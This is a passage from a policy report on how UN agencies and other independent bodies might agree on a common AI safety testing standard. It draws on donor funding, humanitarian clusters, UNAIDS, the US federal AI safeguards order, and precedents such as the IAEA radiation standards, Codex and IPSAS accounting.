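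MOPAN (2026), a network of governments that assesses multilateral organisations, reached a similar view of UNDP. It found that UNDP had become stronger and more capable, but that its funding model and the resulting incentives limited its ability to deliver integrated results. Although this is an expert judgement rather than a statistical estimate, it suggests that better management alone won't make an agency cooperate, since UNDP's management was among its strengths.

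### What governments and country teams report

In 2024, 57 per cent of the donor governments that the UN surveyed said they had seen more competition for funding among UN organisations. Donors are well placed to see this competition because they receive the rival proposals, but they may be slower to notice how they contribute to it. The UN report attributes much of the competition to tight earmarking combined with a lack of core funding.

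However, nearly half of resident coordinators reported that their country teams did more joint fundraising in 2024 than in 2023. Both trends can be real, since two organisations might write one proposal together and compete over the next three, depending on what each donor wants to fund. Coordinators also have a reason to report progress on joint fundraising, because promoting it is part of their job.

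The amounts for joint programmes are still modest. In more than half of the countries with UN programmes, joint programmes accounted for less than 15 per cent of the resources in the common plan. The Joint SDG Fund had paid out $348 million through 347 programmes since 2019, or about $1 million per programme, which the participating organisations had to divide among themselves.

Host governments have a much more favourable view. In the *Report of the Chair of the United Nations Sustainable Development Group* (2026), 88 per cent of them credited resident coordinators with helping to reduce duplication, up from 56 per cent in 2019. They may mostly notice that they now have a single contact. Organisations can compete fiercely for a donor's money in Berlin or Washington without the host country's health ministry hearing about it. The question also asked governments to compare the present with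 the years before the reform, which is hard for officials who were not in their posts then.

### Can donors buy coherence?

Donors could respond by making their money conditional on a common standard. This looks feasible because a few donors provide most of the funding. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom gave 48 per cent of the money that UN organisations received from governments in 2023. At WFP, the UN refugee agency and the International Organization for Migration, three donors provided about two-thirds of government funding. If the main donors had written the same AI test into their grants, they could have reached almost every large agency.

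The United States is now using money to press for changes at the UN. According to Hendra, it said in a recent diplomatic note that it aimed to pay a significant part of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carried out nine "quick win" reforms. The United States owes $2.036 billion to the UN's regular budget, which is $3.45 billion for 2026, so the Secretary-General can hardly ignore the offer. This is leverage rather than coherence among governments, because the United States alone chose the conditions and others may want different reforms.

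A donor's influence also lasts only as long as its funding. Total development aid from the main donor countries fell by $50 billion in 2025, and US cuts made up three-quarters of the decline. An AI standard that agencies had adopted mainly to keep their US grants would have lost much of its support within a year.

The form of the payment also matters. If a donor offers the agency in the earlier example a $5 million grant for a vaccination project on condition that it adopts the AI standard, the agency may still have to find the $1 million cost of adoption elsewhere. An extra $1 million in core funding would cover it. Donors who want a common standard might therefore achieve more with a small unrestricted payment than with a much larger project grant, although a desperate agency would probably accept either.

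### How donors' requirements multiply

There is better evidence for the opposite claim, that donors' conditions create rival requirements. *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (Miranda Hita, 2025) examined the issue across 28 organisations for the Joint Inspection Unit, using interviews, a sample of funding agreements, and questionnaires to the organisations, 20 resident coordinators' offices and 32 donors.

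Miranda Hita sorted donors' requests into seven categories: audits, evaluations, investigations, risk, programme monitoring, financial reports and reviews of an entire organisation. Many donors now want progress reports based on their own indicators, which may differ from those the organisation uses. Others ask for new lists of risks in their own format. Some agreements let a donor freeze its money as soon as it learns of an allegation, before any investigation.

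Almost 60 per cent of the organisations reported that they lacked the capacity to handle these requests. They have an interest in saying so, but Miranda Hita also found that competition for funding sometimes leads organisations to accept onerous conditions, as one would expect if none can afford to refuse. An agency that objects to a badly designed AI test could lose the grant to one that does not.

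In the budget example, suppose eight donors provide the $80 million in equal parts, and each requires its own AI test at a cost of $300,000. The agency then spends $2.4 million a year on tests, or 12 per cent of its core funds if the donors do not pay for them. A common test costs $1 million, but it replaces only the tests of donors who accept it. If three donors accept it, the agency spends $2.5 million in total, which is more than before. If four accept it, the total is $2.2 million, so the common standard saves money only if at least half of the donors recognise it.

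Donors have harmonised some of their demands before. MOPAN exists partly so that governments can assess an organisation together, and Miranda Hita lists its assessments alongside those of individual donors. But the review found that the Funding Compact and several similar initiatives had done little to simplify reporting. If members keep carrying out their own assessments, a joint one may just add to the total.

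Some organisations told Miranda Hita that donors' requests had also helped by setting clear minimum standards for new risks, such as those on data privacy and on environmental and social safeguards. This is the best evidence in the review for conditional funding. It suggests that a condition is most useful where an organisation has no adequate rule of its own, as may be the case with AI. The benefit is much smaller once several donors have each set their own rules.

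None of the seven categories is specific to AI, but a funder could still have tied money to an AI safety standard through a data privacy clause or a review of the whole organisation. Governing bodies might not know, because they see little of donors' conditions. Miranda Hita recommended that management report to them regularly on such conditions by the end of 2027, which would make any AI requirements much easier to find and compare.

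Both claims about conditional funding are partly right. A donor can use funding to change one agency's rules, but agencies will adopt a common standard only if the donors want the same thing. This moves the coordination problem from the agencies to the governments that fund them, where it may be easier to solve because there are three or four large donors and several dozen UN organisations. The Funding Compact's record is a reason not to expect too much.

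The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) proposes that the next Secretary-General refuse conditions that prevent the UN from carrying out agreed mandates. This would protect agencies from donors with narrow interests. But a food agency's managers could use the same argument against a safety rule that slows deliveries, so someone would still have to judge which conditions really obstruct a mandate.

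### Does scarcity bring sharing or rivalry?

The UN system expects its revenue to fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027. The UN refugee agency cut its workforce by 30 per cent in 2025, and the UN's regular budget for 2026 pays for 21 per cent fewer posts than the year before. In principle, organisations with less money have more to gain from sharing costs, but also more to lose if a rival wins the next grant.

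So far there are signs of both cooperation and competition among UN organisations. They have continued to merge their offices and support services, and 57 per cent of UN personnel now work in shared premises. But country teams gave coordinators' offices lower ratings in 2025 for their help with partnerships and fundraising. The UNSDG attributes this to tight budgets, which reduced the available money and "fostered competition". Hendra, drawing on MOPAN's survey of cost-cutting, adds that abrupt and uncoordinated cuts are making it harder for organisations to work together.

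The pattern makes sense if organisations compete over work that donors see but are willing to share the rest. An agency loses no visibility by sharing a building, but it may lose a grant by letting another agency lead a project. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* shows that core and earmarked contributions to UN development organisations both fell in 2024, which left few agencies able to offset a loss of one with more of the other. The OECD also warns that competition for money can push organisations beyond their traditional areas and blur the division of labour. AI is an obviously tempting area to move into, because almost any agency can describe some of its work as an AI project.

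Depending on funding, agencies could either share AI testing or compete to provide it. If three agencies each planned to spend $1 million on tests, they might build one shared service for $1.5 million and pay $500,000 each. They would probably end up with a common standard simply because they used the same tests. But if donors began to fund AI safety generously, each agency might prefer to run its own service and bid for the money.

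Agencies would have less reason to fight over a shared service if it had a secure budget of its own. Resident coordinators' offices are a rough precedent. Only 33 per cent had all their core professional staff in 2024, but 64 per cent did in 2025. The UNSDG credits this increase partly to $53 million from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through assessed contributions. That money arrived while voluntary contributions to the coordinator system were falling to their lowest level since the system began. Assessed funding is still vulnerable, as the unpaid US dues show, but it means coordinators don't have to rely entirely on the donors whose grants their country teams also want.

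## Case studies of lead agencies

Agencies that want a shared AI testing service have to decide who will run it, and some may refuse to use one that a rival runs. One agency could lead, two could lead together, several could sponsor a joint secretariat, or all could accept an outside coordinator with no programme of its own.

| Form | Who gains authority | Who bears the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
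| One agency leads | The lead, on matters beyond its own programmes | The lead, in staff and money, and the members, in time | UNICEF on water and sanitation in emergencies |
| Two agencies co-lead | Both, for part of the subject or for all of it | Both, including the time they spend agreeing with each other | UNHCR and the Red Cross federation on shelter |
| Joint secretariat | The secretariat, over the common plan and data | Donors to the common budget, and the sponsors when it shrinks | UNAIDS |
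| Outside coordinator | The coordinator, over meetings and contacts with government | Whoever funds the coordinator's office | Resident coordinators since their separation from UNDP |

Co-leaders can divide a subject or share all of it. In emergency shelter, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) leads in conflicts, and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies convenes the other organisations after natural disasters, according to *The State of Humanitarian Shelter and Settlements 2018* (2018). The cause of the emergency therefore determines who is in charge. UNICEF and Save the Children jointly lead on education without dividing the subject, so they have to agree on each decision. ITU and UNESCO, which jointly lead the UN system's working group on AI, could use either model.

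### A sector for each agency

The humanitarian cluster system assigns each sector of relief work to a named lead agency. It grew out of the weak response to the crisis in Darfur in 2004 and 2005. People who had fled their homes without crossing a border fell outside the agencies' usual mandates, and no agency was responsible for helping them. In September 2005 the heads of the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum of UN bodies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), agreed to divide the work among agencies. WHO took health, WFP logistics, and UNHCR the protection of people displaced by conflict.

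A lead agency chairs the meetings of its cluster, looks for gaps in the response, and answers to the humanitarian coordinator, the official who leads relief work in the country. According to the Logistics Cluster's *Humanitarian Response Architecture*, the lead is also the "provider of last resort", which means it must fill any essential gap that nobody else fills, as far as access, security and funding allow.

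*Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) draws on interviews with more than 400 people, 334 survey responses and detailed studies of Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Uganda. In the survey, 68 per cent of respondents said organisations had become better at filling gaps. In northern Uganda, for example, the protection cluster found organisations running duplicate programmes in the same region, and one of them agreed to move to an area that had none.

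The duty to lead changed the lead agencies at least as much as it changed the other members. UNHCR had no presence in south and central Somalia before it took the lead on protection there, but by 2007 it had a network of more than 30 national partners. This expansion probably went well because an agency can expand its own work without persuading anyone outside it. A lead agency for AI safety might similarly improve its own testing long before it changed anyone else's.

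The duty of last resort did not work. Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which a lead had acted on it or a country team had invoked it. Many needs went unmet, above all in Somalia, but the leads responded by pressing donors for money and looking for other organisations to do the work. Nobody had settled how severe a need had to be to trigger the duty, or who would decide. The leads also lacked the money to act on it. The agency in the earlier budget example controls $20 million of core money, so it could not fill a $30 million gap even if it stopped everything else. One suggestion was a special fund for leads to draw on.

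The evaluators also asked five questions about accountability, and the answer to each was no. For example, agencies' country directors were not formally accountable to the humanitarian coordinator, and the coordinator could not replace a lead that performed badly.

Two years after their heads endorsed the cluster system, most IASC members had not written it into their own policies. Agencies were already doing more than their policies required, but what they did depended heavily on who held each post. WFP was an early exception. It was adding cluster duties to its logistics officers' terms of reference, a small step that would pass those duties on to each officer's successor.

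Lead agencies paid for their new role partly from their own budgets and partly through joint appeals. In 2006 they asked donors for $38.6 million to build capacity and received $25 million. In 2007 they asked for $62.5 million and had received $22.1 million by mid-October. The shortfall that year varied widely by cluster, with logistics receiving 72 per cent of its request and agriculture 6 per cent of the $3.3 million it sought. An agency that accepts a lead role on the promise of later funding is therefore taking a risk.

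### What the clusters achieved by 2010

*Cluster Approach Evaluation 2* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) examined six countries, including Haiti and Myanmar. Clusters had by then raised more than $57 million through global appeals. Coordination cost several million dollars a year in each country that used clusters, but this was less than 1 per cent of humanitarian aid. The evaluators concluded that the benefits "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings.

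That is a modest verdict after five years, but they pointed out that donors and agencies pay for coordination, while the people and countries in crisis suffer when there is none. An agency could therefore find a cluster a nuisance even if it was good value overall. The same is true of a common AI test, because the harm to families whom a faulty screening tool wrongly rejects does not appear in any agency's budget.

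Both evaluations found some progress on common standards. In 2007 clusters were helping their members develop standards and guidelines, and by 2010 members were adopting common positions on operational questions and spreading local standards. Members still had little accountability to the humanitarian coordinator but were more accountable to one another. Some participants told the 2007 team that clusters created peer pressure to perform better. A lead agency without the power to give orders can still let members see which of their peers are performing poorly.

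The estimate of costs and benefits relies mostly on the judgement of people who worked in the system. Staff turnover was so high that many of those interviewed in 2007 had never seen the earlier arrangements. The evaluators sensibly gave more weight to people who had, but this left them with fewer witnesses. The evidence that clusters shut out local organisations is stronger, because both teams found this in the field. Steets and colleagues reported that clusters had in several cases weakened national and local capacity, partly because agencies set them up without checking what already existed.

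Agencies later became more selective about activating clusters. In some early emergencies they had activated as many as 11 without asking whether each was necessary. The IASC's *Cluster Coordination Reference Module* (2012) called for activation to be "more strategic, less automatic and time limited", and only where nobody was addressing a need. An AI lead role could also have an end date, though an agency that has hired staff for it will probably argue for renewal.

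### A secretariat with eleven sponsors

UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, dates from 1996. It has a secretariat and 11 cosponsors (ten UN agencies and the World Bank). The secretariat maintains the common strategy and the data, while the cosponsors have most of the technical expertise. A unified budget pays for the secretariat and gives cosponsors some money for HIV work. UNAIDS also has its own board, with 22 governments as voting members and the cosponsors and NGOs as non-voting members.

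This design gives the secretariat authority over the common plan but not over the cosponsors, because each answers to its own board. The unified budget was supposed to give the secretariat influence over them. An independent evaluation of the UN's work on AIDS from 2016 to 2019 found that cosponsors' capacity for HIV work had shrunk after their shares of the budget fell. They had evidently not treated HIV as work to fund from their own core money regardless of what they received from the unified budget.

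The Joint Inspection Unit's 2019 review of UNAIDS dealt mainly with the secretariat's accountability. UNAIDS had so many sponsors that each could easily assume another was overseeing the secretariat. The inspectors wanted a limit on the Executive Director's time in office, an independent oversight committee, and rules that spelled out the board's duty to oversee the secretariat.

In 2025 the UNAIDS board and the UN Secretary-General put forward different plans for UNAIDS, which tested who can close a joint body. In June the board endorsed a five-year, two-phase transition, with approval of the second phase due in June 2027 (Gichuki, *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*). In September the Secretary-General's UN80 proposals included a plan to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and move its expertise into other UN bodies. The board's bureau was concerned that the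 UN80 report did not reflect decisions the board and the Economic and Social Council had already taken, according to UNAIDS (2025). In October the full board reaffirmed its own plan (UNAIDS, *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration*, 2026).

The UNAIDS board rejected the closure a year later, in October 2026, and chose to turn the secretariat into a smaller "hub". Cullinan (2026) reports in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* that the secretariat had already cut its staff from 608 to 294. Its budget for 2026 was $85.1 million. The hub will keep four functions: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and accountability, and support for communities. The working group behind the plan wants the cosponsors to do the technical work.

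The cosponsors thus gain authority over the technical work and take on much of its cost while their own budgets are falling. The earlier evaluation gives some reason to doubt that they will pay for it. A joint secretariat for AI safety would face the same risk if it wrote good tests but relied on its sponsors to run them.

The case also shows how durable a joint body can be once it has its own board and supporters. The Secretary-General could propose closing UNAIDS and will have to appoint an interim head when the Executive Director's term ends in December, but could not overrule the board. Such durability protects a safety body from a hostile leader, but it would equally protect a body that was no longer useful.

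### Orders from the White House

US federal agencies have their own tasks and staff, but most also answer to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews their spending and management. In April 2025, OMB directed them to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that fell short. They could waive a safeguard that would unacceptably impede a critical operation if they reported the waiver.

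The federal AI risk management requirement is about as direct as a common AI standard gets. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and checked their published lists of AI uses.

| Response to the deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Filled in the required information | Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
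| Withdrew or retired some uses | Veterans Affairs (four), State (one) |
| Removed the high-impact label | Energy (two), Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Still lacked some safeguards or information | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

The order clearly had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use, a step no UN country team could have required of its members. But some of the agencies with the most sensitive uses published nothing, including Homeland Security, which uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A government shutdown had affected parts of the department, but agencies had known the deadline for a year and had been preparing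 for similar safeguards since March 2024.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives figures for the whole government except defence and intelligence. In the 2025 lists, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

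This figure may overstate the problem. An agency can test a system and leave the form blank, and agencies began publishing these lists in January, before the deadline. Veterans Affairs has most of the high-impact uses, so its April update alone could have improved the total considerably. But agencies compiled the lists themselves, so a completed form does not prove that anyone ran the test.

### Who decides what counts as high-impact

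The safeguards apply only to uses labeled high-impact, and each agency labels its own systems. An agency can therefore avoid the safeguards by deciding that a person, not the AI, is the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact but agencies judged not to be. Including them would have raised the number of high-impact uses from 445 to 555.

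Some of these judgements are surely reasonable. The uses that the Department of Energy relabelled include Microsoft's Copilot for office software, which is far less consequential than deciding who gets a benefit. Others are more worrying. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 32 had lost their high-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight had gained that status. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

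Central policy had made these downgrades easier. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly" influenced an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI system is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

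A central authority that can impose a standard on all institutions can also weaken it for all of them. Autonomous institutions that had adopted the standard by agreement would have to renegotiate it, and some might keep the stricter version. This is an advantage of consent, but only if the institutions have already agreed on a strict standard.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress, providing an independent check that most UN arrangements lack. GAO cannot order an agency to change, but it publishes its findings, and Congress can act on them. Its recent audits suggest that the gaps are not limited to paperwork.

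One set of rules requires agencies to use a common repository to share what they learn from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies were buying the technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not prepared to share their lessons because their policies did not require anyone to collect them.

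GAO also found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had not consistently disclosed its AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. The SBA had identified no high-impact uses, which may be correct but is harder to trust when its list of uses is unreliable. GAO also found gaps in the standard itself, concluding that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy problems that experts had identified.

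The Department of Defense has a department-wide chief digital and AI officer, yet GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the department's forum for responsible AI lacked defined roles and a meeting schedule. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that no requirement for their system matched the department's principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 systems by February, so a sample of ten is too small to give a good estimate of how common these problems are.

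Auditors also depend on agencies to give them records. In September 2026 GAO reported on how six agencies had protected data when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting initiative, used their systems. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies withheld records and that two of them disputed GAO's authority to investigate. An agency could refuse to hand over AI test results on the same grounds, although this audit did not concern AI rules.

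Unlike the UN reforms, the American order had a fixed deadline, a single list of safeguards and a credible instruction to stop. Autonomous bodies could agree to the first two, and to publishing comparable lists of their AI systems, without a superior, but they would find it much harder to reproduce the instruction to stop. The order did not supply skilled staff, settle which systems were risky or verify what agencies reported, and bodies that act by consent will have to solve those problems too.

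### Regulators that cooperate by consent

The UK's regulators for competition, data protection and communications founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the financial regulator joined as a full member in 2021. The forum has a small staff to organise joint work, but it cannot order its members to do anything, and each keeps its own legal duties and budget.

The mandates of two members, the competition and data protection regulators, clashed over Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These cookies track people across websites. Removing them would have helped privacy but might have left Google's advertising rivals with less data than Google. In 2021 the two regulators published a joint statement on how their aims fitted together. In 2022 the competition regulator accepted binding commitments from Google and involved the data protection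 regulator in overseeing them. Google later abandoned the plan, so the regulators never had to apply the arrangement to the finished product.

In April 2024, the forum began piloting a joint advice service on AI. A company whose question fell under at least two of the regulators could get a single informal answer instead of having to reconcile their views itself. The service was much less than a common standard, because the answers did not bind the regulators and companies chose whether to ask. The government paid for the pilot, so it is not good evidence that the regulators would have funded the service themselves.

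A committee of the House of Lords argued in 2021 that the forum needed a basis in law and that regulators should have a duty to cooperate. The government disagreed, but Parliament could still impose such a duty if the regulators failed to cooperate. That possibility may encourage them to reach agreement, and UN agencies face no comparable pressure. The British case therefore gives more reason for optimism about four regulators with a common legislature and a history of working together than about several dozen agencies with separate boards.

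The forum dealt with conflicting obligations, which OMB's order largely left to individual agencies. OMB let agencies waive a safeguard that obstructed their work, whereas the British regulators tried to work out what two conflicting duties required in a particular case. The regulators' approach is slow and needs people who know both fields.

### Referee and competitor

A lead agency usually runs programmes in the sector it leads and raises money for them. Rivals may suspect it of writing standards that favour its own work or of using the chair to attract donors. The cluster evaluations show that this worry has a basis. In 2007, international NGOs were receiving a growing share of their funds through lead agencies, and complained that the agencies made grants slowly. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, UNICEF helped manage five clusters and two rapid-response mechanisms. An NGO is unlikely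 to criticise a lead agency that pays its staff. Steets and colleagues later warned that members' financial dependence on a lead could threaten humanitarian principles such as independence.

The conflict of interest could be more serious with AI. Suppose the food agency has built a tool for screening aid applicants and also leads the group that writes the common test. It knows its tool's weaknesses better than anyone, so it could write a test that doesn't check for them, without saying anything false. It might do this unintentionally, since engineers tend to test for the failures they have already fixed.

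The obvious remedy, giving the lead role to a body with no programmes, has its own drawbacks. Stoddard and colleagues called it "a persistent fallacy" that an agency can coordinate well where it has little or no presence. Such agencies lacked the knowledge to settle technical disputes and had little influence over the organisations doing the work. A coordinator without programmes also has less to show donors. The UNAIDS secretariat lost more than half of its staff, while UNHCR, which runs large operations, cut its workforce by 30 per cent in 2025. This comparison is only suggestive, because donors may have turned away from AIDS for other reasons. The resident coordinators faced a similar problem, as they won trust after leaving UNDP but gained no authority over their country teams.

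OMB escapes this trade-off because it runs no such programmes and still has the President's authority behind it. No UN body is in that position, so agencies would need an easier way to separate the roles, such as dividing them within the lead agency. An overwhelming majority of Stoddard and colleagues' interviewees thought it crucial for a cluster to have a full-time coordinator, and the evaluators wanted stronger guidance on appointing people without programme duties. Such a coordinator can still draw on the agency's expertise, but also depends on the agency for their next promotion. Adding an NGO as co-lead may help, since Steets and colleagues found that this improved partnerships, but an NGO that relies on the lead agency for grants won't be much of a check on it.

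For an AI standard, agencies could instead divide the tasks. The lead agency, chosen for having the best engineers, would write and maintain the tests, and a body that builds no AI tools for the sector would decide whether each tool passed, starting with the lead agency's own. The second body would need far less money than a full coordinator because it would not run a field operation or invent the tests. It would need enough expertise to notice when a test had been made too easy, and a budget the lead agency did not control.

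## Case histories of common standards adopted by independent organisations

Independent organisations already share standards for radiation safety, food, accounting and gender equality. The radiation and food standards are mainly for governments to follow, while the accounting and gender equality standards cover UN organisations' own conduct. Outside auditors check the accounts, but organisations in the gender equality scheme grade themselves.

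### Radiation standards with eight sponsors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its first basic safety standards for radiation in 1962. Colgan, Delattre and Pinak explain that its statute allows it to apply safety standards to its own operations and, when a state asks, to that state's nuclear activities. But radiation also affects factory workers, hospital patients and food, which are the responsibility of other agencies. The current edition, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), therefore has seven co-sponsors, including WHO, the ILO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the European Commission.

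The sponsors took the science from outside bodies. A UN scientific committee estimates how radiation harms people, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent group of experts, recommends limits. The sponsors turned this work into 52 requirements, according to training slides in Tokai University's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2025). This probably made it easier for them to agree, since no agency had to accept a rival's numbers.

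The IAEA organised the drafting of the standards and published them, and the other sponsors contributed staff time. Governments bear much of the cost of compliance, because they pay the inspectors and run many of the hospitals and reactors that must meet the limits.

Each sponsor approved the standards under its own procedures. The IAEA's March 2011 draft, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources*, named six sponsors and listed the European Commission and the UN Environment Programme only as "potential sponsors". The IAEA published an interim edition that November, which let it start using the new standards without waiting for every sponsor to approve them. By the time the joint edition was published in 2014, the Commission and the Programme had both become sponsors.

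According to the IAEA, the requirements take their force from the sponsoring organisations' own statutes, so each sponsor adds only the authority it already has. The ILO, for example, has had a treaty on protecting workers from radiation since 1960, and *Ionizing radiation*, a chapter of an ILO code for workplaces, refers employers to an earlier edition of the joint standards for details. The European Union (EU) wrote its own version of the standards into a directive that binds its member states.

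An organisation that declined to sponsor the standards would suffer no penalty. A state can also ignore them, except in nuclear projects for which it wants the IAEA's help. Even so, many countries have gone well beyond endorsing the standards and written them into law. National regulators check hospitals, factories and reactors, so how well people follow the standards depends on each country's regulator. The IAEA sends teams to review the regulators, but only by invitation.

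### WHO, the IAEA and the agreement of 1959

WHO and the IAEA share the radiation standards but have also been central to a long dispute about who may speak on radiation and health. In an agreement of 28 May 1959, WHO recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility for developing peaceful uses of atomic energy but kept its own right to work on all aspects of health. If either agency plans an activity in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

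Critics read this as a veto for the IAEA. NIRS (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, argued that an agency promoting and regulating nuclear technology has a conflict of interest and should stay out of health studies after accidents. The 1986 Chernobyl accident made the argument much more heated. Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy* repeats campaigners' allegations that WHO took five years to visit the heavily contaminated areas and did not publish the proceedings of two conferences on the disaster.

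According to a comment piece in The Guardian, campaigners began a daily vigil outside WHO's offices in April 2007. Global Issues' *Nuclear Threat Draws WHO and Civil Society Closer* (2011) reports that after the 2011 Fukushima accident they demanded that governments amend the agreement and give WHO full responsibility for the subject. Jean Ziegler, then an adviser to the UN Human Rights Council, told IPS that WHO considered the nuclear agency alone to have responsibility for the victims of an accident.

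WHO has denied this reading since at least 2001. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation that sides with the critics, quotes WHO's statement that the agreement does not imply "a submission of one organization to the authority of the other". WHO has the stronger legal argument, because the clause requires consultation, not consent, and similar clauses are common in agreements between UN agencies. In 2013 WHO also published its own assessment of Fukushima, which found a higher lifetime risk of thyroid cancer for girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected areas. WHO would probably not have done so if it needed the IAEA's permission to publish bad news.

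Some of the campaigners' claims are also misleading. They say WHO puts the deaths from Chernobyl at fewer than 50, but that counts only the deaths UN experts had attributed to radiation by 2005. The same experts expected up to 4,000 deaths eventually among the people most exposed.

Less visible influence is harder to rule out. WHO might avoid a study that would annoy a partner it works with every year, and unlike a veto, that decision would leave no record for outsiders to see.

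The dispute remains unsettled, but the two agencies still work together. Governments have left the agreement in place, and WHO has stated publicly that it remains independent. The IAEA (2023) described to WHO's member states a "longstanding and close partnership" covering cancer, nutrition and patient safety. Joint sponsorship gave WHO a formal say over radiation limits but did not settle who should investigate an accident. Agencies that share an AI standard could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing beforehand that each may publish its own findings after consulting the others, even if the others object.

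### Food standards with trade consequences

FAO's governing conference established the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1961, and WHO's assembly approved the joint programme in 1963. The Commission writes standards for matters such as pesticide residues, additives and labelling. Its members are now 188 countries and the EU. FAO and WHO convene committees of scientists to assess the risks, and government delegates then decide the standards.

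FAO and WHO spend a few million dollars a year on the Commission's small secretariat in Rome, with FAO paying the larger share. Governments that host the Commission's technical committees pay for their meetings. This keeps costs low for the two agencies, but a poor country may struggle to send experts to meetings on several continents.

The two governing bodies gave their consent once, when they set up the Commission, and do not vote on each standard. For decades, however, a standard had little effect until individual governments formally accepted it, and few did. The Commission abolished this procedure in 2005, after another organisation had made it largely irrelevant.

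That organisation was the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its agreement on sanitary measures, in force since 1 January 1995, a country whose food safety rules conform to Codex standards is presumed to be complying with the agreement. A country may set stricter rules, but it needs a scientific justification for them, and an exporting country can challenge the rules. The Codex standards remained voluntary, but departing from them became risky.

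The first big test came in July 1995, when the Commission adopted limits for several growth hormones in cattle by 33 votes to 29. The EU kept its existing ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, and the United States and Canada complained to the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU did not have to copy the Codex limits but had not supported its ban with an adequate risk assessment. From 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million.

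The EU accepted retaliatory tariffs from the United States for a decade without giving way. In 2009 it agreed to import more hormone-free beef without tariffs, and the United States began to lift the retaliatory ones. This was a mandate clash between an organisation responsible for keeping trade open and governments that wanted to protect consumers as they saw fit. The parties contained the clash through compensation, while each kept its own view of the science.

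Trade consequences also made the standards harder to agree on, because delegates had more reason to fight over them than over recommendations that everyone could ignore. In 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67, which is a weak basis for claiming that the limits represent an international consensus.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission has no inspectors. Importing countries check food at their borders, and exporting countries watch for unjustified trade barriers. This works best for food that crosses a border, since foreign governments have little reason to check vegetables that a farmer sells in the nearest town. Governments have written many Codex standards into their rules, and the food trade generally follows them, but compliance and independent checking are less consistent elsewhere.

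### Accounts that an outsider can fail

UN organisations began trying to harmonise their financial statements in 1980, according to *Preparedness of United Nations System Organizations for the International Public Sector Accounting Standards* (Biraud, 2010), a Joint Inspection Unit report. They first wrote their own common rules, the UN System Accounting Standards, which appeared in 1993. An organisation could depart from the basic assumptions as long as it disclosed this and gave its reasons. Auditors also had the awkward task of judging organisations by rules those organisations had written. Biraud concluded that the standards were not truly common and therefore not credible.

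In 2005 a joint task force asked the organisations which outside standards they would prefer. Eleven favoured the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS), which a board under the International Federation of Accountants writes for governments, and ten favoured the rules that large companies use. Ten out of 12 respondents agreed that full adoption of any outside standard might not be possible in the short to medium term. Five months later, on 30 November, the CEB's management committee unanimously recommended IPSAS, with a deadline of 2010.

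Biraud attributes this turnaround to pressure from the task force and the management committee. The chosen standard had only one more supporter than its rival, but most organisations would evidently rather have a common standard they had not chosen than none at all. This is roughly what theory predicts for a dispute between rival standards. Neither option belonged to a UN agency, which also helped.

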